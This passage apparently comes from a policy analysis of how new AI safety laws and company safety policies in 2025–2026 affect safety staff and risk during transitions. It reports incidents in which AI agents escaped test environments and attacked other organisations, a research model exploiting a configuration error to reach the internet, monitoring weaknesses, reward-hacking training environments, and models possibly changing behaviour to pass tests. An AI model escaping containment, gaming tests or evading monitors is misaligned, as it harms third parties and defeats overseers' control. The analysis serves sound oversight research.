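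Twelve digital industry associations also thought the third draft's reporting duties were still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

The final Code cut the number of safety and security commitments to ten, partly by merging duties. Companies must reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate or that they aren't following it. They must still update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month. Microsoft therefore got part of what it wanted. A company that keeps improving the same model must still write regular reports, but these will cover new changes to the model.

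The 75% target disappeared along with the other performance indicators. Instead, the Code requires evaluation teams to have adequate staff, computing power and engineering support. That gives companies room to automate, but "adequate" is harder for a regulator to check than a percentage.

Vague wording also adds work at the start, because lawyers and engineers have to agree on what it requires. Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, said the final Code was simpler than the early drafts but still had broad, vaguely worded testing duties and too much bureaucracy. This extra work should decrease somewhat as the AI Office explains what it will accept.

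The long drafting process mainly reduced the time companies had to prepare. CSIS noted that the Act set a deadline of the end of April 2025 for finishing the Code, so that companies could prepare for August. The final version appeared on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see final iteration of EU code of practice*, reported that the guidelines and the template for describing training data were still missing that day, and that the Commission was informally discussing a grace period. The late Code could have caused a serious rush if companies had not had an extra year before fines could begin.

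The law firm Slaughter and May noted that several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. Most large developers signed the final version. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

*Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models*, from MLex, reported that Microsoft signed too, so it presumably found the final workload acceptable. Its earlier warnings may still have been right, because the text had since changed and refusing to sign had a disadvantage. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detailed answers. A company worried about its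 engineers' time might therefore sign to save some of it.

### Who was ready

The first laws mostly required the best-prepared companies to do what they were already doing. Brundage wrote that most of the relevant companies had already voluntarily promised to assess and limit major risks. SB 53 also lets developers decide much of what goes into their safety frameworks, then requires them to follow what they wrote. This supports Jessica Ji's expectation that complying with the California law would be fairly easy.

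Even familiar work can take longer once the law requires it. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking a commitment in its framework, so lawyers are likely to check every sentence with the engineers who have to carry out the commitments. Those conversations take time away from testing. They may also reveal that the company isn't doing something it claims to do, which would benefit safety.

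Some companies were much less prepared, even after a year without fines. A year after the AI Act's model duties began, more than 30 AI companies had neither published the required summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some may offer only older models, which have until August 2027 to comply. The missing documents also concern copyright and transparency more than severe risks.

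Brundage's estimate doesn't apply to companies starting from nothing. They would have to write a framework, design tests and set up incident reporting, probably with few safety staff. Their transition would be harder than a large developer's, but it would disrupt less existing safety work.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says supervision had been very cooperative until then. In its requests, the Office assumed that companies had used the grace period to work out which rules covered them and to write the necessary documents.

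One set of requests was for the missing summaries of training content, and the other was about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Lawyers can write much of the response to the first set, but only the people who test and monitor a model can provide the details for the second. According to Christoph, the maximum fine for failing to answer a request properly is 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher.

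In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. On 6 November, it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said several American states were also investigating.

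If the same people had to answer the August, October and November questions, they faced at least three rounds in less than three months, on top of the incidents. That could overload a small incident team. But these accounts don't cover who wrote the answers or how many hours they spent, and neither the companies nor the Commission appears to have published such figures.

Virkkunen's comments also suggest that the questions had some safety value. She said the companies had sent incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A developer that has to search its records to count incidents is doing compliance work, but it also needs that count to make its systems safer.

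Formal investigations would take more of these people's time. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, says the Commission might open them in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

It also isn't settled whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Brundage had noticed this gap in the second draft and warned that a model could harm the EU before being released.

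Until the Commission or a court settles the question, companies may have to prepare for both answers. For instance, they might write incident reports on unreleased models in case the law requires them. That would be transitional work in the strict sense, because it would end once the question was settled. The reports might still be useful for safety even if the law does not require them.

### Staffing at the AI Office

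The AI Office has to learn the new system as well. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI said only about 35 people worked on enforcement, and Stan put the evaluation unit at 36. The last two figures probably each describe a single team rather than the whole office.

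Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed the 38 extra posts, which still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists. But Christoph describes the office as significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The compliance and safety teams together had 72 people in July 2026, and not all of them may supervise those models. The changes that postponed the high-risk duties also made the office responsible for more products, including AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model.

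It is unclear whether a small regulator makes more or less work for companies' safety staff. Fewer officials can ask fewer questions, which leaves engineers more time for testing. But companies may wait longer to find out whether their documents are good enough, and write extra ones in the meantime in case they aren't. More than 30 companies had missing summaries, almost one for each member of the compliance team. If their answers are long, the office may take months to read them.

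Unlike Britain's offshore regulator, which has to approve safety cases, the AI Office doesn't have to approve a model before release, so a slow review wouldn't keep the model off the market. But it could let an inadequate test go unnoticed for longer.

Touzet wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This would probably focus it on the greatest dangers, but most of its questions would then go to the safety teams with the most important work to do. Whether this lowers risk depends on what the office asks.

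### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, just before the AI Act's enforcement date. If developers had left compliance work until the last minute, July would have been one of their busiest months. The timing fits transitional risk, but it also fits several other explanations, so it doesn't show that the law caused the attack.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that AI agents had become more capable, so a weakness in a test environment that earlier models couldn't exploit had become dangerous. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen listed incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models. The AI Act's duties for model providers don't apply to the independent evaluators, so their own compliance work is unlikely to have caused their incidents. But the Code increased demand for outside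 evaluations, which may have overstretched some evaluators.

By July 2026, the AI Act's model duties had applied for eleven months and SB 53 for six. Large developers had probably finished most of their first documents by then, unless they had treated the enforcement date as the deadline. Reporting duties and press interest may also have brought more incidents to light.

To blame a law for a particular failure, an investigator would have to trace the failure to compliance work. For example, an engineer might have postponed a check on the test environment to finish a report, and so missed the weakness that an agent later used. Nobody appears to have described such a case publicly. If one were found, the investigator would still have to ask whether the same law had prevented other incidents by making companies test more or fix problems sooner.

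The Code may eventually make this easier to study. Companies must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, and their reports must include the chain of events. If researchers could see those records, they could count incidents by the day they happened instead of the day they were reported, and check whether failures became more common in the weeks before compliance deadlines. They would still need records from before August 2025, but until then companies had no common rules on which incidents to record.

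## AI companies changing their own safety rules

AI developers wrote safety rules for themselves before any law required them to, so they already have experience of introducing new rules. Anthropic published the first safety framework from a frontier developer, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also tightened how they contain and monitor their models, partly because AI agents under test had got into other organisations' computer systems. The companies chose these requirements and could change any that proved too hard, which they can't do with a legal duty. Most of what outsiders know about the effects of these changes comes from the companies themselves.

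### The move to stricter safeguards

The policy originally consisted of if-then commitments. If a model gained a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place or stop. It designed one of these sets, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to make a model's weights harder to steal and to prevent people with fairly modest resources from using the model to make chemical or biological weapons.

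Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, on the web page where it logs changes to the policy. The plans included four layers of protection against misuse and 17 kinds of security measure, such as limiting access to the model weights and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. Many of the security measures already existed. The company activated ASL-3 seven months later, in May 2025.

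Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had done this "at reasonable costs", but gave no figures for staff or hours. It said the policy had led it to build better classifiers, which scan prompts and answers for dangerous content. Writing a public report on the safeguards also helped the company understand the risks, so some of the documentation was useful straight away.

Anthropic also narrowed its security requirement on 14 May 2025, when it amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control from the requirement. Anthropic called the revision minor. Unlike Britain's offshore regulator, which let companies finish some of the work late, Anthropic dropped part of the requirement.

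The same version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to act promptly to reduce interim risk to an acceptable level if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. This clause dealt with the original hazard, but not with problems caused by installing the safeguards, such as tests skipped for lack of time.

### Late tests and missing filters

In October 2024, after its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic disclosed four lapses. In one, staff finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit because they were improving their methods for drawing out the models' abilities. Anthropic then doubled the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The old deadline evidently made good testing harder, but the new one let models improve for twice as long before Anthropic had to test them again.

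Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting a model attempt a task several times and counting its best answer, so they may have understated what it could do. In the other two lapses, the tests didn't match the policy's wording. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track compliance.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a larger lapse, which the company later disclosed in one of its risk reports. If some of those chats ran without the filters after May 2025, the transition to ASL-3 lasted longer than the activation date suggests.

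### Did the policy divert safety staff?

The employee who led the next rewrite of Anthropic's policy thought that introducing new safety rules could raise risk. He argued that safety-minded staff often do much of the work such policies create, which can take them away from what should be their top priorities. He also worried that the effort to protect model weights had led Anthropic to neglect small, unglamorous security improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

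This is better evidence of diversion than Microsoft's prediction about the Code of Practice, because he had watched a frontier developer carry out its policy. But he had been pushing to change that policy for about a year, and he didn't say how many hours went into compliance or what work went undone. He also believed that without the policy, Anthropic's models would have been easier to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons. If the company was concentrating on the wrong kind of security, the harm would last until it changed the target, so only part of it would be transitional.

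The old policy may also have made honest testing harder. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had a reason not to make that declaration. Unlike diversion, this pressure takes up no staff time and is strongest before the stricter rules apply.

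### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's rewritten safety rules, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections, but it made stronger security against theft by states a recommendation and dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It also added a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

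Anthropic said its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic also thought that a company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels on its own.

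Critics thought Anthropic was loosening a promise as it became harder to keep. Williams and Freund think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own policies without adding similar reports. They suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, to give some protection against diversion. Overall, though, their view became more positive, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep.

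Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had already criticised the company for leaving out a 2023 promise to define certain warning-sign tests before training ASL-3 models. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had a defined process for changing the policy, including board approval.

A company that can rewrite its own safety rules can drop a duty because it wastes safety staff's time or, just as easily, because it is merely inconvenient. To tell which reason applied, outsiders would need to know what staff did with the time they saved, and Anthropic hasn't published that.

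Anthropic has also revised its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four times since February, or about once every five weeks, reaching version 3.4 on 8 July. The first revision mostly clarified the wording, but the next two changed the substance, for example by revising the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It isn't clear how much work the revisions created for safety staff.

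The risk reports are probably more demanding, because each has to cover all the company's public models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed one report and found a section more reassuring than the evidence justified. Anthropic accepted the criticism and said the issue would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but published the report anyway. A shortage of time seems to have affected this report, but it is unclear whether it also affected safety work.

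### Product engineers move to security

Anthropic began moving people to security on a large scale in early April, about six weeks after the rewrite, when its security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The move began before the July incidents, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered it together with the pauses that followed them.

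Researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

A developer can staff a large safety effort without drawing on its safety teams, at least if its leaders are willing to delay products. But product engineers can't replace every specialist. They can reduce the number of accounts with access to model weights, but most couldn't design a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. They also need help at first. If each of the 150 engineers had needed two hours a week from an experienced security engineer, that would have taken up the time of more than seven full-time specialists. Anthropic said that its security effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary,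 but didn't say whether this included safety research.

Some of what the engineers did, such as retiring outdated systems, was ordinary security work that the old policy may have crowded out. That fits the employee's complaint, but Anthropic gave other reasons for the effort, including more capable models and its own growing use of AI agents.

Anthropic acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest of the incidents it disclosed in July took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argues that Anthropic gave no indication in its answers that its own systems would ever have caught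 the incidents.

The timing is consistent with the security effort diverting people's attention from another danger. But Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of its evaluation records, after the tests had finished, and there is no evidence that it checked fewer records during the security effort, so the gap may have existed before the effort began.

### Pausing while systems change

That April, Anthropic also paused all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These environments are tasks that a model practises, with rewards for success, and a flawed one can teach the model to cheat. Anthropic paused the changes because it was producing environments faster than it could check them, and the human reviewers who had to judge each automatic warning had fallen behind. During the pause, some teams rebuilt the checking system while the people who had built the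 environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments and put them back into use only after they were fixed.

The freeze dealt with overload by stopping new work while staff cleared the backlog, but reviewers still dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe how organisations come to accept repeated warnings as normal when no disaster follows, as NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They argue that this could happen at AI developers, which write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. Growing used to warnings could explain why reviewers dismissed correct ones, but so could tiredness or a detector that produced many false alarms.

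After the July incidents, both companies paused more of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, and checked each type of work before resuming it. The company also wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended before starting its largest planned training run. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* gives the length of that pause.

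| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments | About a month |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, after the July incidents | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
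| OpenAI, after the July incidents | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |

Neither company's published policy seems to have forced these pauses. Dropping its promise to pause didn't prevent Anthropic from stopping some training within six months. But these pauses were partial and followed visible failures, so they don't show whether the company would stop everything because of a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

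A pause is useful during a transition because it can reduce a hazard while a company's staff are busy changing their systems. In the earlier illustrative model, with its starting values, risk stays above its old level for about seven months. If a pause removed all the extra risk in the first month, it would cut the total extra risk by about 30%, because risk is highest at the start.

Real pauses remove less risk than that. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI kept working on customer products, so any danger from models already in use remained. The pauses were also much shorter than the adjustment. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, as saying in August, "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

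The September incident came about a month after OpenAI described its new protections. It isn't clear whether the configuration error was already there or whether the rebuilding introduced it, which would be transitional risk in the strict sense. During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

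Some of the work that new safety rules create will continue after they are introduced. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. When a serious alert arrives, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Frequent false alarms would interrupt the people whose time is most valuable.

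An ordinary legal deadline is unlikely to lead a company to move 150 engineers or stop training. After July, the danger was obvious and public, and much of the new work reduced it directly. But a developer that has to write a safety framework by 1 January has little reason to accept what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic's move to ASL-3 is more like complying with a new law, because the company followed a schedule and faced no crisis, but it has published less about who did the work.

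### What a company loses by halting tests

Stopping evaluations also creates risk, because developers use them to learn what a model can do before customers or attackers find out. Anthropic got no new results from its outside cybersecurity evaluations while they were on hold. This matters less if a company has also stopped training and releasing models, but much of Anthropic's other work continued.

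Running a model can also reveal problems that existing tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier evaluations hadn't covered. Staff used those failures to design new tests before restoring limited access. Anthropic admitted in a follow-up on its own incidents that its checks before release had not revealed problems this severe. It has since added tests for them, including a deliberately misconfigured challenge that has no permitted solution.

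Anthropic's outside evaluators could resume testing only under new conditions. They must confirm before each evaluation that the test system is sealed, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and monitor the evaluation as it runs. These precautions are sensible after what happened, but they shift some of the compliance work to the evaluators, who may run fewer tests.

OpenAI limited its own loss by restarting safety and alignment work first when it moved research to its more secure systems. Many other uses of Astra, then its most advanced unreleased model, stayed on hold.

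## What would lengthen or shorten the period in AI development

A transition does more harm if compliance work takes up a larger share of safety staff's time (c in the earlier illustrative model), if that share falls slowly (τ), or if the rule's benefits are slow to arrive (θ). Some features of AI development make each of these worse, and others make it better. Nobody has measured these numbers at an AI developer, so the direction of an effect is usually clearer than its size.

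### Few people can do the work

Companies don't publish how many safety staff they have. Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. xAI didn't reply, and the other three said the estimate was too low but declined to give their own figures. Anthropic said Glass.ai's count of 119 for the company left out many people whose daily job is to reduce risk.

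If Anthropic has roughly 119 safety staff, the three extra employees that Brundage thought a well-prepared company would need equal about 2.5% of them. Diverting that many safety staff would be a small loss, unless they were among the few people who can test for a particular danger.

A burden that is small for a whole company can also be large for one team. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. The same share of 11,000 employees would be about 150 people. If the 373 safety staff did all that work, it would take up two-fifths of their time. In practice, lawyers and accountants would handle much of it, because it would concern tax, employment and similar matters.

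Hiring could reduce the strain, and *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) looked for suitable people in consultancies. It estimated that 403 organisations with about 3.3 million employees had 1,121 highly technical machine-learning researchers in total, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. Of the 97 companies then approached about a trial of technical safety work, 20 applied, eight were invited, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation. So there are capable people outside the AI developers, but finding and checking them takes time.

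Less expert recruits may not help much with testing. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that ten thousand of them couldn't replace a hundred leading experts, because they would mostly write easy or medium questions that all the best models can answer. The argument is theoretical, but if it is right, a company can fix a shortage of writers by hiring much faster than it can fix a shortage of test designers.

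Experienced people also leave. Zvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026. Robinson complained about safety culture, not paperwork, but whoever takes over has to learn the job just as new laws make those reports more important.

### New models bring the work back

An oil platform changes slowly, so its second safety case can repeat much of the first, but frontier AI developers release new models every few weeks or months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a July 2025 draft of the law, describes a requirement that developers publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, covering risk assessments, safeguards and the reasons for release. A developer could reuse its earlier reasons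 if they hadn't materially changed, which would save time on a minor update but not on a model with new abilities.

Test methods are changing too. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues wrote in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that there were no established best practices for testing dangerous capabilities. Two years later, Anthropic still found its own thresholds more ambiguous than expected. When a company replaces a test, its staff have to describe the new one and explain why the results differ from the old ones, so compliance work declines more slowly.

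A bigger change comes when a model becomes dangerous enough to need a different kind of safety argument. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on "inability arguments", meaning arguments that a model isn't capable of causing serious harm. Once a model is capable of it, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't use its abilities to do harm, and the methods for showing either are much less developed. A company could therefore have to start learning the second kind of argument just after the first has become routine. Much of this extra work would be necessary without any law, so only the part that the law adds counts as compliance work.

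### Laws that overlap and may change again

California's legislators knew that New York was planning a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The committee added a 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers instead of matching New York's. This was reasonable for safety, but it gave companies more deadlines to track rather than a common one.

According to Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Anthropic has been circulating a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. This would override most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stricter regulation, criticizes the draft and relies on a leaked text.

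One federal law would probably mean less work than three state laws in the long run. But safety staff would first have to learn another set of duties, and companies might put off work on state duties they expected to disappear. If the state duties ended before their federal replacements began, the risk they were meant to reduce would go unregulated in between.

The elections of November 2026 made new federal duties for AI developers more likely. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the 290 and 67 needed to override a presidential veto. He therefore expects narrower measures with support from both parties, possibly including compulsory incident reports to Congress. A developer already reporting to California, New York and the EU would then have to report to Congress as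 well.

### Too few auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that specialist outside safety evaluators probably have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. The largest government institutes have very different resources. Britain's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart gets $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, so other evaluators can't learn from its unpublished tests.

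The shortage is of auditors who can judge whether an AI developer has tested its models properly and whether its safeguards would hold. Many established firms check ordinary computer security, so a developer can hire one of them to check its passwords and networks.

The California committee proposed yearly independent audits but delayed them until 2030 so that the auditing industry could grow. During an earlier consultation, commenters had warned that there were few evaluators and no agreed standards, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. The committee thought that requiring audits from a set date would help create the market, since organisations would know that customers were coming. Illinois's audits are due to start in 2028, two years earlier than the California draft proposed.

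If the auditors aren't ready, developers could face a queue like the one for European medical device certificates. They could keep selling their models while they waited, unless the law required an audit before release.

### Money, experience and fast software

AI developers also have some advantages over earlier industries. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and most are rich. Schuett and colleagues think this lets them cope with uncertain rules that would be hard on a small business. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, which shows how many people such a company can reassign when its leaders want to. With so few companies, a regulator can also answer each one's questions directly.

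Existing safety frameworks should also shorten the transition, but companies differ widely in how much they already do. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral came last overall although it had signed the EU's Code of Practice, so signing a code evidently doesn't mean that a company is ready to follow it well.

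The greatest advantage may be that software is quick to change. An offshore company needed years to build new shelters, while an AI developer can sometimes add a filter for all its users within days. In the illustrative model, if benefits arrive twice as fast (θ = 6 months instead of 12), risk returns to its old level after 5.5 months instead of 7.2, and later reductions offset the accumulated excess after 13.4 months instead of 17.8.

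Retraining a model takes much longer than adding a filter, and a company that has published a model's weights can't recall or shut down other people's copies. Mistakes in software spread quickly, so rapid changes need careful checking by staff who are already busy.

### If the danger is growing

The illustrative model assumed that risk would have stayed constant without the rule. If risk would instead have doubled every year as AI systems became more capable, the whole formula gains a factor of 2^(t/12), with t in months. The doubling rate is invented, like the model's other numbers.

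The rule still raises risk for the first 7.2 months, compared with having no rule. The accumulated excess peaks at the equivalent of 1.03 months of risk at the starting level, up from 0.90. But it is fully offset after about 14.8 months instead of 17.8, because the rule's benefits come when there is more risk to reduce.

If the company begins the same transition a year later, the transition adds twice as much risk, because it diverts the same share of staff time but each hour of lost safety work does twice the damage. The excess risk then peaks at the equivalent of about 2.05 months of risk at today's level.

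Frequent revisions could keep risk elevated indefinitely. In the most extreme case, each revision restores the full diversion and erases all of the benefit. If that happens at least every seven months, risk never returns to the level it would have had without the rule.

Most revisions wouldn't be so destructive, because a company doesn't have to undo a repaired shutdown procedure when the rule changes. If it keeps the benefits and each revision only adds paperwork, the size of the revision matters most. With a revision every three months and the other starting values unchanged, risk eventually stays below its no-rule level if each revision initially takes up less than about 8% of safety staff's time. Small, regular updates can therefore do less harm than an occasional complete rewrite.

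### Compliance work done by AI

If AI systems could do the paperwork, much of the diversion might disappear. O'Keefe and Frazier call this "automated compliance" and expect future AI agents to run safety tests, watch for incidents, file reports, follow changes in the law and answer regulators' letters. Regulators could use AI too. If a company's system could query the regulator's system about a rule's meaning and get an answer almost at once, staff would spend less time preparing for several possible interpretations.

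AI agents couldn't automate all of the work. They can't guard a data centre, and some tests need people to try to misuse a model in ways that nobody has thought of yet. Automation also can't shorten a compulsory waiting period.

O'Keefe and Frazier also propose an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and that either made an untrained person 50% more likely to engineer a pathogen or halved the cost of doing so. The law would take effect one month after the US commerce secretary found that an automated tool could identify such models. The tool would have to be available to every company for at most $10,000 per evaluation, wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless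 models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, and produce a summary that a person could check. These figures are placeholders that legislators could change.

The 1% limit on missed models would be very hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a tool met the limit, officials would have to test it on about 300 dangerous models without a single miss. That many different dangerous models probably don't exist, and proving that each was dangerous would take the slow human studies that the tool is supposed to replace. Officials could test many versions of one model instead, but a tool that missed one version would probably miss the others too. The secretary would have to rely on judgement, or the law might never take effect.

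There is little evidence so far on reliability. None of the AI models that took the consultancies' safety work trial passed it. Newer models might do better, and filling in a form is easier than safety research. But an AI tool could share the weaknesses of the model it was checking, especially if the same company built both. Buhl and colleagues warn that future models may change their behaviour strategically to pass tests. Specialists would therefore have to check the important results, so AI tools would save them less time than full automation would.

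Staff who write a safety document may discover a hazard while writing it, and that benefit may be lost if an AI system writes the document and a manager signs it unread. In the illustrative model, if automation halves both the diversion and the rule's benefit, risk takes just as long to return to its old level, and the temporary harm and the permanent improvement are both half as large.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger could start a rule too late if dangerous abilities arrived before the tools for compliance. The table shows how much that delay might matter, again assuming that background risk doubles every year. Each figure is the total change in risk over the next two years compared with having no rule, measured in months of risk at today's level.

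| When the rule starts | If it eventually cuts risk by 20% | If it eventually cuts risk by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Now, with the full diversion | 4.2 less | 0.8 less |
| In a year, with the full diversion | 1.2 more | 2.6 more |
| In a year, with no diversion | 2.8 less | 1.4 less |

Starting the more useful rule now is better than waiting, even if AI could do all the compliance work for free in a year. The less useful rule is better delayed until compliance is automated, provided the automation arrives on time. A trigger therefore best suits rules with a lot of paperwork and modest benefits. Rules that force companies to fix a serious danger should take effect without waiting for better software.

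A legislature could also encourage automation without delaying the rule. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest inspecting companies less often if they use an approved compliance tool properly. That would reward early adopters, but a fault in a popular tool could cause several developers to miss the same problem.

### Phasing in and grace periods

A phased introduction spreads the work over time, and it helps most when the duties that most improve safety come first. For example, a regulator could require incident reports immediately and delay audits until there are enough auditors. But delaying a duty leaves in place the danger it would have reduced. If risk doubled every year, it would be 16 times as high after a four-year delay to audits.

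Choosing at random which companies adopt the new rules first would give researchers a comparison group, but with only five to eight developers under SB 53, even a large effect could look like chance. The last companies to adopt the rules would also keep the original risk the longest.

The EU's one-year grace period covered every model provider, including the 30 or more that still hadn't published their training summaries when it ended. The California draft's grace period was narrower. It gave companies 30 days after a warning to correct violations, such as late reports, that were unknowing and put nobody in danger. This protects staff from a rush over minor paperwork, and it leaves much less risk in place than a general delay because companies still face immediate punishment for dangerous breaches.

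### Principles first, details later

Rules can also start out general and become more specific. Schuett and colleagues recommend first requiring developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level, while regulators and outside experts closely monitor how they do so. More detailed rules would follow as good practice emerged and regulators gained expertise. Some duties could be specific from the start, such as reporting particular facts about a model.

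Starting with principles and moving to concrete rules later should reduce diversion at a company with good safety practices, because it can keep those practices instead of replacing them with a method chosen by the government. It also avoids making every company use a test that will soon be out of date. American nuclear regulation instead started with concrete rules and later moved towards principles.

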